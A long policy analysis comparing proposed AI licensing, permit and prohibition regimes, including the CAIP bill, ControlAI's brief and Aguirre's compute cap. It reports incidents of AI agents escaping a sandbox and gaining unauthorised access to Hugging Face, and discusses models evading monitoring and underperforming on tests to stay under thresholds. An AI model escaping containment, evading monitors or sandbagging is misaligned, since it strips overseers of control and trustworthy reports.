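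A small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, but that argument supports some capability triggers much better than others. The early test in S.B. 1047 measured general performance, so it would have covered more and more start-ups with ordinary models as costs fell. A test for a specific dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, would cover far fewer start-ups, and it would be hard to justify exempting those few just because they are small.

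The Institute for Law & AI points out that concern about limiting innovation should vary with the market. The concern is more pressing where many small start-ups are trying to bring AI into fields like healthcare than where a few large, well-funded companies develop frontier models. An efficient start-up with a near-frontier model fits neither case, because it has a small company's resources but poses the risks of a frontier developer.

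Congress's FRONTIER Act avoids burdening start-ups by basing duties on training compute and company finances rather than capability. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Heavier duties begin with companies that have $50 million in revenue and have spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. A start-up that matched the largest companies' models with 10^25 operations would have no duties under these rules.

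As a compromise, METR's sample framework suggests that every developer run a few cheap tests for dangerous abilities, regardless of compute, and that only those whose models scored high pay for thorough evaluation. Putting a few thousand questions to a finished model costs far less than training it, so even a small company could afford the first step.

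## Permits and licences for high-concern models

The 2024 CAIP bill would require the developer of a high-concern model to get four permits, for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights and deployment. Suppose a company with 20,000 H100 chips wants to train a language model with 10^26 FLOP and expects it to match the best models on sale. This expectation is enough to make the model high-concern, because the definition covers systems at or very near the frontier.

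### The four applications

Marram's hardware permit would cover one collection of chips. According to Mowshowitz, the agency would score the company's plans for checking and controlling its customers, its cybersecurity and its protection against physical theft. If Marram later bought another 5,000 chips, the agency would probably consider that a substantial change, and the company would have to apply again.

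The training application is longer, and the agency would score Marram on how well it provides:

- the maximum capabilities it intends the model to have;
- an explanation of why those capabilities are safe;
- a theory that predicts how they will develop during training;
- a plan for dealing with any departure from the prediction, up to halting the run and telling the government;
- a maximum compute budget and a schedule;
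- protection against the model escaping during training;
- a plan for who, inside the company and in government, gets which information and when;
- a way to detect attempts at unauthorised access.

The prediction and the plan for departures from it are meant to work together. Marram might predict that its model will not be able to find new software vulnerabilities by the end of training. If the model found one in the sixth week, Marram's plan would commit the company to stopping training, even though nobody had misused the model.

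A training permit also covers only the features the applicant declared. If Marram decided in the third month to let the model read images, it would need a new permit. Mowshowitz asked Google's Gemini model what counts as a feature, and it guessed that even a button for clearing the chat history might count, while a gain in the model's speed or efficiency would not. He pointed out that efficiency matters more for safety and wanted the drafters to clarify the clause.

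Once Marram has trained the model, it needs a permit to keep the weights, and the permit covers only that set. The agency would consider how well the company prevents theft, whether it restricts access to permit holders, whether it knows who its customers are, and how dangerous the weights are. Developers usually save many intermediate copies during training, each with slightly different weights, so the agency would have to decide whether one permit covers them all.

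The deployment permit covers the final version of the model and a specific set of users. Marram would need evidence that the model is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions, meaning roughly that it reliably behaves as its developers intend. It would also need plans for tracing the model, monitoring it, shutting it down, preventing later modifications from making it riskier, and stopping people from using or copying it in countries without adequate AI safety laws. Mowshowitz objected to the last requirement because he thought a company with good enough precautions should be able to serve users anywhere.

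The agency would then weigh the dangers by asking whether the model could speed up AI research, survive or copy itself without help, or contribute directly to a catastrophe such as a biological attack. If Marram got a permit to serve hospital researchers and later wanted to sell the model to the public, it would have to apply again.

### Scores, judges and appeals

The scoring factors for all four permits include the applicant's plans for liability insurance and for detecting and reporting incidents, its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. The agency could also demand outside audits, penetration testing (in which hired hackers attack the system), limits on compute, watermarks and insurance. The agency would have to explain why it left out any of the listed precautions.

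The bill lists the factors but leaves the criteria to the agency, which would update them at least once a year. The choice of criteria could change the result. If the agency awarded up to ten points for each of the eight items in the training application and set the pass mark at 60, an applicant with nine points on seven items and none for preventing escape would pass with 63. Mowshowitz wanted more of the items to be fixed requirements for this sort of reason. He also worried that a company would spend heavily on chips and staff without knowing what score it needed.

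Three randomly chosen AI Judges, who are humans appointed by the Administrator, review each application with help from private technical evaluators. They have 60 days to approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. The drafters foresaw that the agency might lack the capacity to meet the deadline, but Mowshowitz thought they did not take that risk seriously enough.

Random selection makes it harder to lobby a judge in advance, but it also makes the outcome depend partly on luck. If 30 per cent of the judges would refuse Marram's application and two votes decide, the application would be refused about 22 per cent of the time. If a single refusal is enough, it would be refused about 66 per cent of the time. Jules Robins, who praised the bill for resolving disagreements in favour of refusal, would presumably prefer the stricter rule.

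If the panel refuses, Marram can go to an appeal board with a fixed membership, which may reconsider the application from scratch, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards because a permit system should above all avoid approving a dangerous model, whereas criminal courts give defendants several chances mainly to avoid convicting innocent people. He would have preferred a lower standard and only one attempt to meet it. But Robins noticed that the bill gives a second official in the agency legal standing to contest a decision if the head is not cautious enough, though he feared that confidentiality rules could get in the way.

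Suppose Marram applies for its hardware and training permits on the same day, and the panel sends the training plan back for revision. A second 60-day review would end on day 120, and the training run would end on day 236. Marram could get its weights permit while the model trained, but the deployment permit covers the final version, so that review would have to wait until training ended. The panel would decide on about day 296, so the permits would have added 180 days to a 116-day project, not counting any appeal.

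### What ControlAI and Aguirre would ask of the same company

Under ControlAI's brief, Marram would need a training licence, because its run is ten times the threshold, and a compute licence, because its chips are 200 times over the limit for data centres. The risk plan in the training application must match the voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, so the licence would mainly turn existing promises into a legal condition.

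The application licence would mostly affect Marram's customers. A bank that used the model to answer questions about mortgages would get automatic approval, because it would not significantly increase the model's capabilities. A start-up that connected the model to software so that it could work unsupervised for days might not get it. The brief does not specify who decides whether an increase is significant. If the applicant decides, the licence amounts to registration, but if the regulator examines each application, approval isn't automatic. A successful model could have thousands of business customers, so the regulator would probably have to trust the applicants and check a sample.

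ControlAI's proposed regulator would have a board that could order any model or application shut down, and a scientific group to advise it. The two-page brief has no scoring system, deadline or right of appeal. It is too short to be expected to include them, but a statute would need all three. The shutdown power most needs a right of appeal. The comparable power in the CAIP bill is temporary. Neil Chilson wrote in Reason that the Administrator could close the whole frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority, and Green-Lowe replied that such an order would lapse after two months unless the President approved it.

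If Marram's model counted as RT-3 under Aguirre's tiers, the company would need approval for its safety and security plan before training and a safety case before release. The company would describe what it will do in the plan, then have to argue from evidence about the finished system in the safety case.

For example, Marram might claim that the chance of its model copying itself to outside computers is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Its evidence might be that the model has at most a 1 in 100 chance of trying, and that the company's monitoring would miss at most 1 attempt in 100. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000, but only if they are independent. A model capable enough to try might also be good at avoiding the monitoring. If the monitoring missed half of its attempts, the risk would be 1 in 200. Assessors would spend much of their time looking for connections like this.

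An applicant can pass a points system despite a serious gap, as the one who scored nothing for preventing escape did with 63 points. A safety case with no evidence on escape fails, however good the rest of it is. Aguirre's requirement that RT-3 systems have a kill switch nobody can remove works the same way, since strong cybersecurity would not make up for a missing switch.

| Stage | 2024 CAIP bill | ControlAI's brief | Aguirre's RT-3 |
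|---|---|---|---|
| Running the hardware | Permit for one collection of chips | Compute licence above 10^17 FLOP/s | Extra checks on clusters that reach 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Training | Permit, scored on eight items | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Government approves a safety and security plan |
| Keeping the weights | Permit for one set of weights | No separate licence | No separate approval |
| Release | Permit for one version and one set of users | Licence for applications built on the model | Safety case |
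| Decision | Three judges, then an appeal board and the courts | National regulator | National authority |
| Deadline | 60 days | None stated | None stated |

### The argument for asking before training

Advocates of advance permission argue that some harms would be irreparable and that competition discourages voluntary caution. Someone could accept both premises and still want a regulator to step in only at release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when a company wants to sell a drug.

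The case for a training permit also depends on the premise that harm can begin before release. A thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and a model in testing can act on the outside world. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. The applications did little damage, but Anthropic hadn't meant its agents to submit them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that in July a large number of AI agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents make the premise much stronger than it was when the safety groups wrote their drafts.

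The weakest premise is that a reviewer can tell a dangerous training plan from a safe one before the model exists. The bill calls for a theory that predicts capabilities, and if no good theory exists, the three judges won't be able to supply one. A supporter could answer that the judges need only check whether Marram would notice a surprise and stop. That is an easier task, and it makes the halting plan, the monitoring and the security matter more than the forecast. It also weakens the case for refusing a permit on the grounds that a model is likely to be too capable.

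Finally, the permits have to prevent enough harm to justify their cost. Suppose the process cost $1 billion per model in delay and paperwork, and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. If the judges caught every dangerous plan, the process would pay for itself if the chance of disaster exceeded 1 in 10,000 per model. If they caught only one dangerous plan in ten, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 1,000. People who think large language models pose almost no catastrophic risk will reject the permits on these numbers, which would be reasonable if the risk is that low.

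Some AI companies now accept part of the argument for licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two company proposals published eight days apart. Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed, while the evaluator OpenAI proposed could not block deployment. The institute thought that most of what the regime would need, such as threshold definitions and institutions to carry out the assessments, did not exist yet. The government's power under Anthropic's proposal applies to deployment, so it is closer to the CAIP bill's fourth permit than to its training permit.

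### Discretion, delay and the advantage of incumbents

Mowshowitz worried more about the inclusion of "reputation" among the scoring factors than about almost anything else in the bill. He thought it meant officials could refuse a company that followed every rule because they disliked it, and he imagined the agency denying Elon Musk a permit or locking out newcomers. In Reason, Chilson similarly complained that the agency could attach arbitrary conditions to permits. He also thought that funding the agency from its own fines and fees would give it a motive to impose them.

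Mowshowitz did not think fixed rules would solve the problem. A company with good lawyers can satisfy the letter of almost any technical rule while defeating its purpose. Rules strict enough to work against such a company without considering its good faith would be much harsher on everyone else. He was uncomfortable with the agency's discretion but had no good alternative. A narrower reputation factor might keep most of the benefit. The agency could consider only an applicant's record of breaking permit conditions, concealing incidents or submitting false test results. Marram would then start with a clean record, and an official with a grudge would have to find a documented violation.

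The 180 days that permits added to Marram's project are a long time in this industry. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls by about 42 per cent in 180 days, so a foreign competitor with no such process could start later and train a similar model much more cheaply. The number of applications could lengthen the delay. Twenty developers that each trained two high-concern models a year would file 160 applications, or four per model, even without revisions or substantial changes. With three judges on each application, there would be 480 reviews a year, and the agency would need about 80 judges if each spent the full 60 days on one case at a time.

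The drafters could reduce the delay by changing what happens when the agency has doubts. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* praised a Senate bill for including a presumption of approval and a 90-day review deadline, and said the bill provided a lot of security "at little or no cost to innovation". A presumption of approval requires the regulator to justify a refusal. Robins read the group's own 2024 bill as leaning towards refusal, which is safer if the judges are good at spotting danger but otherwise mostly adds cost.

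The scoring factors and a grandfather clause give established companies an advantage. A company that has already trained five models can show that it forecast their abilities correctly, but Marram has no models to point to. Existing systems are exempt from the permits, so the largest companies could keep selling their current models while Marram waited for its first approval. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned in 2026 against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. The bill does offer support for small businesses, including on fees, but lower fees wouldn't give Marram a track record. An agency could let a newcomer earn one by publishing forecasts for a small training run, say 10^24 FLOP, and then doing the run under observation. This would cost Marram little compared with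 the full run.

### Is a permit a prior restraint?

Will Duffield argued that the 2024 bill is a system of prior restraint. American courts are most hostile to laws that require permission to speak, but the strength of his argument depends on which of the four permits is at issue. It is weaker against a rule about owning chips, which restricts equipment. To challenge a training permit on these grounds, a developer would have to persuade a court that the training calculation is a form of expression. The deployment permit is the most vulnerable to the argument because it determines whether the public may receive a model whose output is mostly text. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026), sees a particularly high risk of political retaliation against a product that can create expressive content.

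In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a state system for approving films before cinemas could show them. It held that such a system must put the burden of proof on the censor, allow only a short delay before a court considers the case, and guarantee a prompt judicial decision. The CAIP bill leaves the burden on the applicant, and Marram can reach a court only after a panel review of up to 60 days and an appeal to a board. If judges applied the film rules to chatbots, they would probably strike down the deployment permit as drafted.

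Courts review permit requirements less strictly when the rule does not depend on what anyone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit requirement for large gatherings in a park without demanding the procedural safeguards it requires for film censorship, but it still expected adequate standards to guide the official who decides. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), it struck down an ordinance that gave a mayor almost unlimited discretion to refuse permits for newspaper racks. A factor as vague as "reputation" could therefore endanger the CAIP bill even if a court accepted that AI permits were about safety and not speech.

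The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals court held that licensing the export of encryption source code was a prior restraint, partly because officials had so much discretion. The full court withdrew the decision when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could issue a new one. A court could treat model weights differently because, unlike source code, they are numbers that nobody can read.

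Duffield's phrase "abjectly unconstitutional" goes further than these cases support, at least for hardware and probably for training. The drafters could answer much of the objection to the deployment permit by deleting the reputation factor, setting a pass mark and requiring the agency to go to court to sustain a refusal. The drawback for the bill's supporters is that the agency would then have to prove danger using evidence that mostly belongs to the developer. Requiring developers to hand over test results would make that easier.

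### American pre-release permission in 2026

In 2026, the United States gained something like a permit system without passing a statute. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and released it only to organisations it had screened. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models. The law firm Jones Walker analysed the order the next day, and *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) called it oversight without obligation.

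The order directs the government to build classified tests of hacking ability. The National Security Agency uses these tests to designate "covered frontier models", so the designation is triggered by capability. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners; an earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days. The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Loring and colleagues concluded that the government could now see the models but lacked "the ability to say no".

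On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. According to Londoño, Anthropic found the ban too complex to enforce and took the models down. The company said that officials had helped test the model and assured Anthropic that it was safe, and that the government later justified the controls with verbal evidence. By mid-July, after private negotiations, Fable was back on sale with tighter safeguards.

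OpenAI had a milder experience. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary "in name only", since the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. Londoño, writing for a libertarian think tank, also called the arrangement licensing in disguise. He considered it worse in some ways than formal licensing because it has no public standards, written reasons or route of appeal.

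*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story reprinted by ChinaTechNews, reports that a White House official said the administration does not approve private companies' releases. The story also cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was dictating which companies could have access. According to MeriTalk, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the President's new Super Intelligence Force, said in October that he wanted candid dialogue that kept the government informed without "holding people back". He was also considering compulsory incident reporting, which would be closer to registration than to a licence.

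Nobody outside the process can easily check these accounts. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

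The episode partly supports both sides of the argument about discretion. OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited release and the reported approval, far less time than a 60-day panel would take. Export controls also let officials act against a model that might have been dangerous, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But Anthropic had no criteria to meet and no board to appeal to, whereas the CAIP bill would have given it scoring rubrics, a deadline and access to a court.

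The bill's reputation factor would have offered little protection, however. In February, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to relax its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. An official who resented that refusal could have marked Anthropic down for its reputation or its "willingness" to carry out plans, and the result would have looked like an ordinary score. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Those checks would be worth adding to any of the safety groups' drafts.

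Since September the administration has relied more on promises. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September that commits them to internal controls, a team to check the controls, outside auditors and a committee of independent directors. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the signatories agreed on 3 December that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Clayton's task force is due to give the President its recommendations at about the same time, 120 days after he created it on 4 October.

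## Prohibition at the top tier

Permit systems normally approve some applicants, but the drafts would block everyone from the most capable AI, at least for a time. The 2024 CAIP bill sets tests that hardly any system could pass. Aguirre forbids models above a compute cap until governments agree to lift it. ControlAI forbids a short list of abilities and activities in models of any size.

### Section 9 of the 2024 CAIP bill

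Section 9 leaves the agency to define "extremely high-concern" systems within 12 months of passage. The rules for deploying them are due within 30 months.

According to Mowshowitz, the section tells the agency to take five questions into account:

- Is the system's architecture fundamentally safe?
- Do its developers have mathematical proofs that it is robustly aligned?
- Is it "inherently unable" to help with weapons of mass destruction?
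- Is it inherently unable to copy itself without human help?
- Is it inherently unable to speed up science or engineering enough to threaten national security?

Mowshowitz answered no to all five for any system that deserved the label. The word "inherently" makes the last three very hard to meet, because it seems to rule out safeguards. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but refuses to explain it could still help someone make one, since people might trick or retrain it. A model that knew no chemistry, couldn't copy itself and was little use to scientists could pass, but it would hardly be extremely high-concern. Mowshowitz concluded that the agency must have misclassified any system that passed. The question about science also excludes much of what people want from advanced AI, because a model that found new cancer drugs quickly could probably speed up weapons research too.

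In *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems*, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues say a proof of safety would require three things: a mathematical description of how the AI affects the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a way to verify that the system stays within them. For a lift controller, the description might take a few pages. For a chatbot, it would have to cover what millions of people do with its answers, and a proof based on a bad description would give little assurance.

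The section is less strict than it looks because it lists these as considerations, not conditions. An agency head who thought a system's benefits outweighed its risks could apparently approve it even if four of them weighed against approval. In Mowshowitz's summary, the future rules also cover only deployment, so the bill's ordinary panel of judges would presumably decide whether anyone could train such a system. He read the section as a plan to forbid creating these systems too, which would make more sense if they are as dangerous as the label suggests, but a supporter of a ban would want the text to state that prohibition.

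The agency could also define the level so high that no system reached it, or so low that it blocked useful models. Mowshowitz compared the missing definition to an IOU and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had left similar gaps in their own safety frameworks.

### The compute cap

The Future of Life Institute (2023) originally proposed requiring prior approval and provable safety from developers at the same training figure. By February 2025, the institute had moved those requirements to a lower tier and proposed prohibiting everything above the figure. Aguirre kept the prohibition a month later.

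In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre explains that he chose to cap compute because it can be counted. He says governments must prohibit some AI, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage powerful general AI. A prohibition needs definitions that are "as crisp as possible", while rules for managing AI can be less exact. He admits that the cap is crude. Unless it were quite low, it probably wouldn't prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, from becoming powerful enough to disrupt society. He relies on liability and the lower tiers to prevent that.

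The cap's wording is less precise than its number. The February table applies the top tier to anything that "uses more than" the compute limits. Aguirre's March table applies it to "any model that also exceeds" them, directly below the row for systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A company with an enormous protein-folding model could argue that "also" means "in addition to meeting RT-3", so its narrow model is legal. A regulator would answer that "any model" includes narrow ones.

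The regulator has the better argument. In the chapter, Aguirre asks for a hard limit on the compute behind "any AI model output", with no exception for narrow systems. He exempts narrow AI from strict liability, so he presumably would have included an exemption here if he had wanted one. A narrow exemption would also be hard to enforce, since a developer could claim it before training and then discover that the model had learned much more than intended. Dropping the word "also" would settle the matter.

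The same sentence creates a harder problem, because it limits the compute behind an output, whereas the table limits the compute used to train a model. Aguirre defines the compute behind an output to include the training of every neural network that contributed to it. Suppose a search company passes each question through three separately trained models of 4 × 10^26 FLOP each. No single model exceeds the cap, but the compute behind every answer exceeds it, at 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, so the chapter prohibits a product that the table allows. The broader rule makes sense against a developer who splits one powerful system into parts, but it would also apply to a product that used one model to check another's spelling.

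### What ControlAI would forbid

ControlAI's rules are closer to criminal law because they list things that nobody may build or do. Three of the four prohibitions in its brief cover superintelligence, AI that improves AI, and escape from a designated environment. The fourth, on "unbounded" AI, forbids developing or deploying a system without a safety case.

The rule has no minimum size, so as written it applies even to a spam filter. A sensible regulator would accept a one-sentence safety case stating that the filter can only sort email, but someone would still have to decide who must write it and who must file it. The brief could avoid this question by requiring safety cases only for models that a quick test had flagged.

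The American version contains a drafting error that a legislator should fix before copying it. It forbids developing or deploying AI "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which, read literally, allows only AI for which no such case can be made. ControlAI plainly meant the opposite, and the rest of the sentence, about keeping AI predictable and controllable, would help a court see that.

Aguirre would add rules of this sort to his cap. In a note, he says it would be wise to forbid intrinsically dangerous development, such as building self-replicating systems, systems designed to escape enclosure, or deliberately deceptive AI.

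### The argument for a ban

The case for a ban has three premises: nobody can control such systems, nobody can test them safely, and waiting does less harm than making a mistake.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) argues that the smarter of two entities tends to take charge, and that the companies building AGI have produced no evidence that they have solved the control problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by contrast, treats AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, as they did with electricity and the internet, and argues that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

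The institute relies on a lack of evidence, which supports a ban for now better than a permanent one. Aguirre accepts this, saying that people may later choose to build some form of AGI that they can really control. If the *AI as Normal Technology* view is right, a well-worded ban on uncontrollable superintelligence would do very little harm, because it would forbid something nobody can build. The harm would come from a badly worded ban that also stopped ordinary tools, so someone who is unsure about the first premise should care a great deal about the wording.

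The premise about testing rests on the fact that testers need a finished system. Once the system exists, a thief can steal it, and the company that paid for it will want to use it. Aguirre calls developing systems and then deciding whether they are deeply unsafe "a dangerous road". He recommends a precautionary principle, since governments find it very hard to withdraw a capability once it has spread.

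The best reply is that developers could approach the dangerous level gradually, training a slightly more capable model, testing it, and continuing only if it behaved well. Anthropic's old rule of testing after each fourfold increase in effective compute is too coarse for this. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, and ignoring better algorithms, the first test would come at 4 × 10^26 and the second at 1.6 × 10^27, beyond Aguirre's cap. Testing at every doubling would allow three tests below the cap. But small steps help only if abilities grow smoothly, which GPT-3's arithmetic did not, and if models behave no better in tests than outside them. Gradual testing therefore weakens the premise but doesn't defeat it, and it is a reason to set a ban some distance above today's models.

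The premise about the ban's harms depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. A Narrow Path proposes measures to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. About 60 million people die each year, or 1.2 billion over that period, and a superintelligent system might have saved some of them. If the delay cut the chance of human extinction from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, it would save 640 million of the 8 billion people now alive, on average. The ban would then lead to more deaths than it prevented only if superintelligence could have prevented more than half of all deaths over the twenty years. If the delay cut the chance only from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, it would save 8 million people on average, and the ban would lead to more deaths than it prevented if superintelligence could have prevented more than one death in 150.

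The calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests favour the ban, and the wealth that people would forgo, which counts against it. The Future of Life Institute says that specialised tools could deliver almost all the promised benefits without AGI, such as fewer road deaths and better cancer diagnosis. If so, the ban would sacrifice little. But people who reject the premise mostly doubt that waiting twenty years would make anyone safer, particularly if some countries didn't wait.

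### When a model counts as superintelligent

ControlAI's brief says that AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". It doesn't say whether the comparison is with an average person, a specialist or the best person in the world, or how many tasks an ability must cover to count as general.

Legislation offers few alternative definitions. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these features: it can work by itself for long periods towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds human thinking in most domains, and it could potentially change itself in ways that plausibly escape human control. The bill would set up a testing programme and would not use this definition to ban anything. A public statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 sets a much higher threshold,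 AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

Suppose a company builds a model that can work alone for days on an office project. It does better than a typical specialist at 70 out of 100 kinds of intellectual work, and better than anyone alive at 10 of those 70. It is worse than a specialist at the other 30, including running a long negotiation and noticing that a client has misunderstood the question.

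| Text | Standard | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's brief | Surpasses human intelligence in general tasks | Yes if the comparison is with typical specialists; no if it is with the best people |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Autonomous, at or above human level in most domains, and able to change itself beyond control | Only if it could also change itself in that way |
| October 2025 statement | Far better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
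| Aguirre's RT-3 | Autonomous, general and expert across a broad range | Probably, but RT-3 requires approval and is not a ban |
| OpenAI's definition of AGI | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Probably, with no legal effect |

The Future of Life Institute quotes OpenAI's definition as evidence that the company wants to replace people, not just help them. The definition also shows a practical risk in ControlAI's rule. Under the stricter reading, a company that achieved its publicly stated goal would commit an offence, and its competitors would have a strong incentive to accuse it of doing so.

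This vagueness matters more because ControlAI's proposed penalties include criminal prosecution. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and a researcher could reasonably ask how much intelligence counts as "human intelligence". Legislators could partly fix this by naming a comparison group and a list of tasks, but they would then face the problems of benchmark thresholds. For example, a developer could train a model to do badly at one task on the list to keep it under the threshold.

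Miotti's own plan suggests that nobody can yet apply the rule precisely. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* discusses the inability to predict exactly what future AI will be able to do. *A Narrow Path* leaves a science for measuring intelligence to its last phase, but it needs such a measure in its first phase to limit general intelligence. Until the science exists, the plan's licences and compute limits have to substitute for that measure.

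### AI that improves AI

The brief says that no AI should improve or build other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". Researchers worry that an AI able to design a better AI could start a cycle too fast for people to follow. But many ordinary activities also fit the words:

- A programmer at an AI company asks a chatbot to fix a bug in the code that loads training data.
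- A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.
- An agent runs fifty small training experiments overnight and recommends the best settings, and a researcher approves them in the morning.
- An agent chooses the design of the next model, starts the training run and reports when it has finished.

The rule exists to prevent the last case, but read literally it forbids all four. The word "particularly" doesn't narrow it, because it only emphasises some of the forbidden cases. On that reading, leading companies would have been in breach for some time. OpenAI wrote in its June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation that it saw early signs of recursive self-improvement, which it described as AI accelerating the development of AI.

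A Narrow Path defines its target more carefully. Its rule concerns "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by hand. The rule would not cover an old-fashioned program that tries out settings for a neural network, because a person wrote it. But a chatbot is a found system, so the bug fix still seems illegal if it helps produce a better model.

starship006 (2024) argued that the safety conditions in ControlAI's plan were fairly costly and that the measures needed to meet them would be unpopular. This clause is probably the best example of such a measure. Literal enforcement would take AI tools away from the people who write AI software. If the regulator ignored ordinary cases, companies would have to guess what else it would tolerate.

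Aguirre's phrase, systems that can "autonomously self-improve", sets a more workable limit. It would allow a bug fix or a distilled model but prohibit an agent that starts its own training run. Overnight experiments remain difficult to classify, because the researcher is making the decision only if they read the results carefully instead of clicking "approve" every morning. A rule could require a named person to approve every training run above some compute level and give written reasons, which an inspector could check. It wouldn't guarantee that the person understood the run, and the gap between approval and understanding is likely to grow as agents get better.

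### The 2026 containment failures

ControlAI's rule against "environmental breakout" requires that AI systems be unable to escape their designated environments. It also bars them from accessing outside systems or networks, even with permission, if the regulator considers the extent of the access unsafe.

The rule looked speculative in 2025. LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious containment failures in the weeks before 24 August 2026. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

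That case would have broken the rule on almost any reading. The rule forbids being *able* to escape, so the escape itself would prove the breach, and nobody would have to show that the agents intended anything or that the company was careless. Other failures might be harder to judge. If a tester mistakenly leaves a network connection open and an agent uses it, the company can argue that the connection was part of the environment, so the agent never left. But the words "designated environments" suggest that the boundary is the one the company meant to set, and on that reading the agent escaped. A company that had never written down its boundaries would have the best defence, which gives companies a reason not to record them. The rule should require developers to declare the boundary before each test.

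The penalties for a breach, which include deleting the system, also need thought. LawAI's summary covers failures that the organisations disclosed themselves. A company that expected to lose its best model might not report a breach. Aviation regulators have the same problem with pilots, and many protect those who promptly report their own mistakes. Similar protection would suit companies that promptly report accidental escapes in testing.

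ControlAI wants to turn Britain's AI Security Institute into the country's AI regulator, but the institute is itself on LawAI's list. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities has to let a model try to use them, so a ban on the ability to escape would affect testers as well as developers. The law would need to exempt authorised testing and set standards for the sandbox. The failures also support the premise that testing such systems is unsafe, although each organisation was able to report afterwards what had gone wrong.

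### Can anyone enforce a ban on an outcome?

A ban on superintelligence forbids a result. An inspector who visits a laboratory during training can see chips, code and electricity bills, but can't see whether the finished model will surpass human intelligence. If the inspector waits to find out and the model does, the ban has already failed. Governments face a similar problem with explosives, so they control detonators and certain chemicals as well as banning bombings.

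An outcome rule gives a regulator authority over a dangerous model that falls below every compute threshold, and it makes clear to company directors what the law is for. But a prohibition has to rely mainly on something measurable, and the obvious candidate is hardware.

Aguirre points out that one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch advanced chips, that another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips, and that a few firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them. A government could therefore verify compliance through a handful of companies. The chips themselves could help, since many already contain security features like those that lock a stolen phone. He describes several uses:

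- A chip could prove its rough location by answering a signed message. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light and has to go both ways.
- A chip could refuse to connect to any chip outside an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
- A chip could run for a set amount of computation and then stop until it received new permission.
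- A training run could produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and compute it used.

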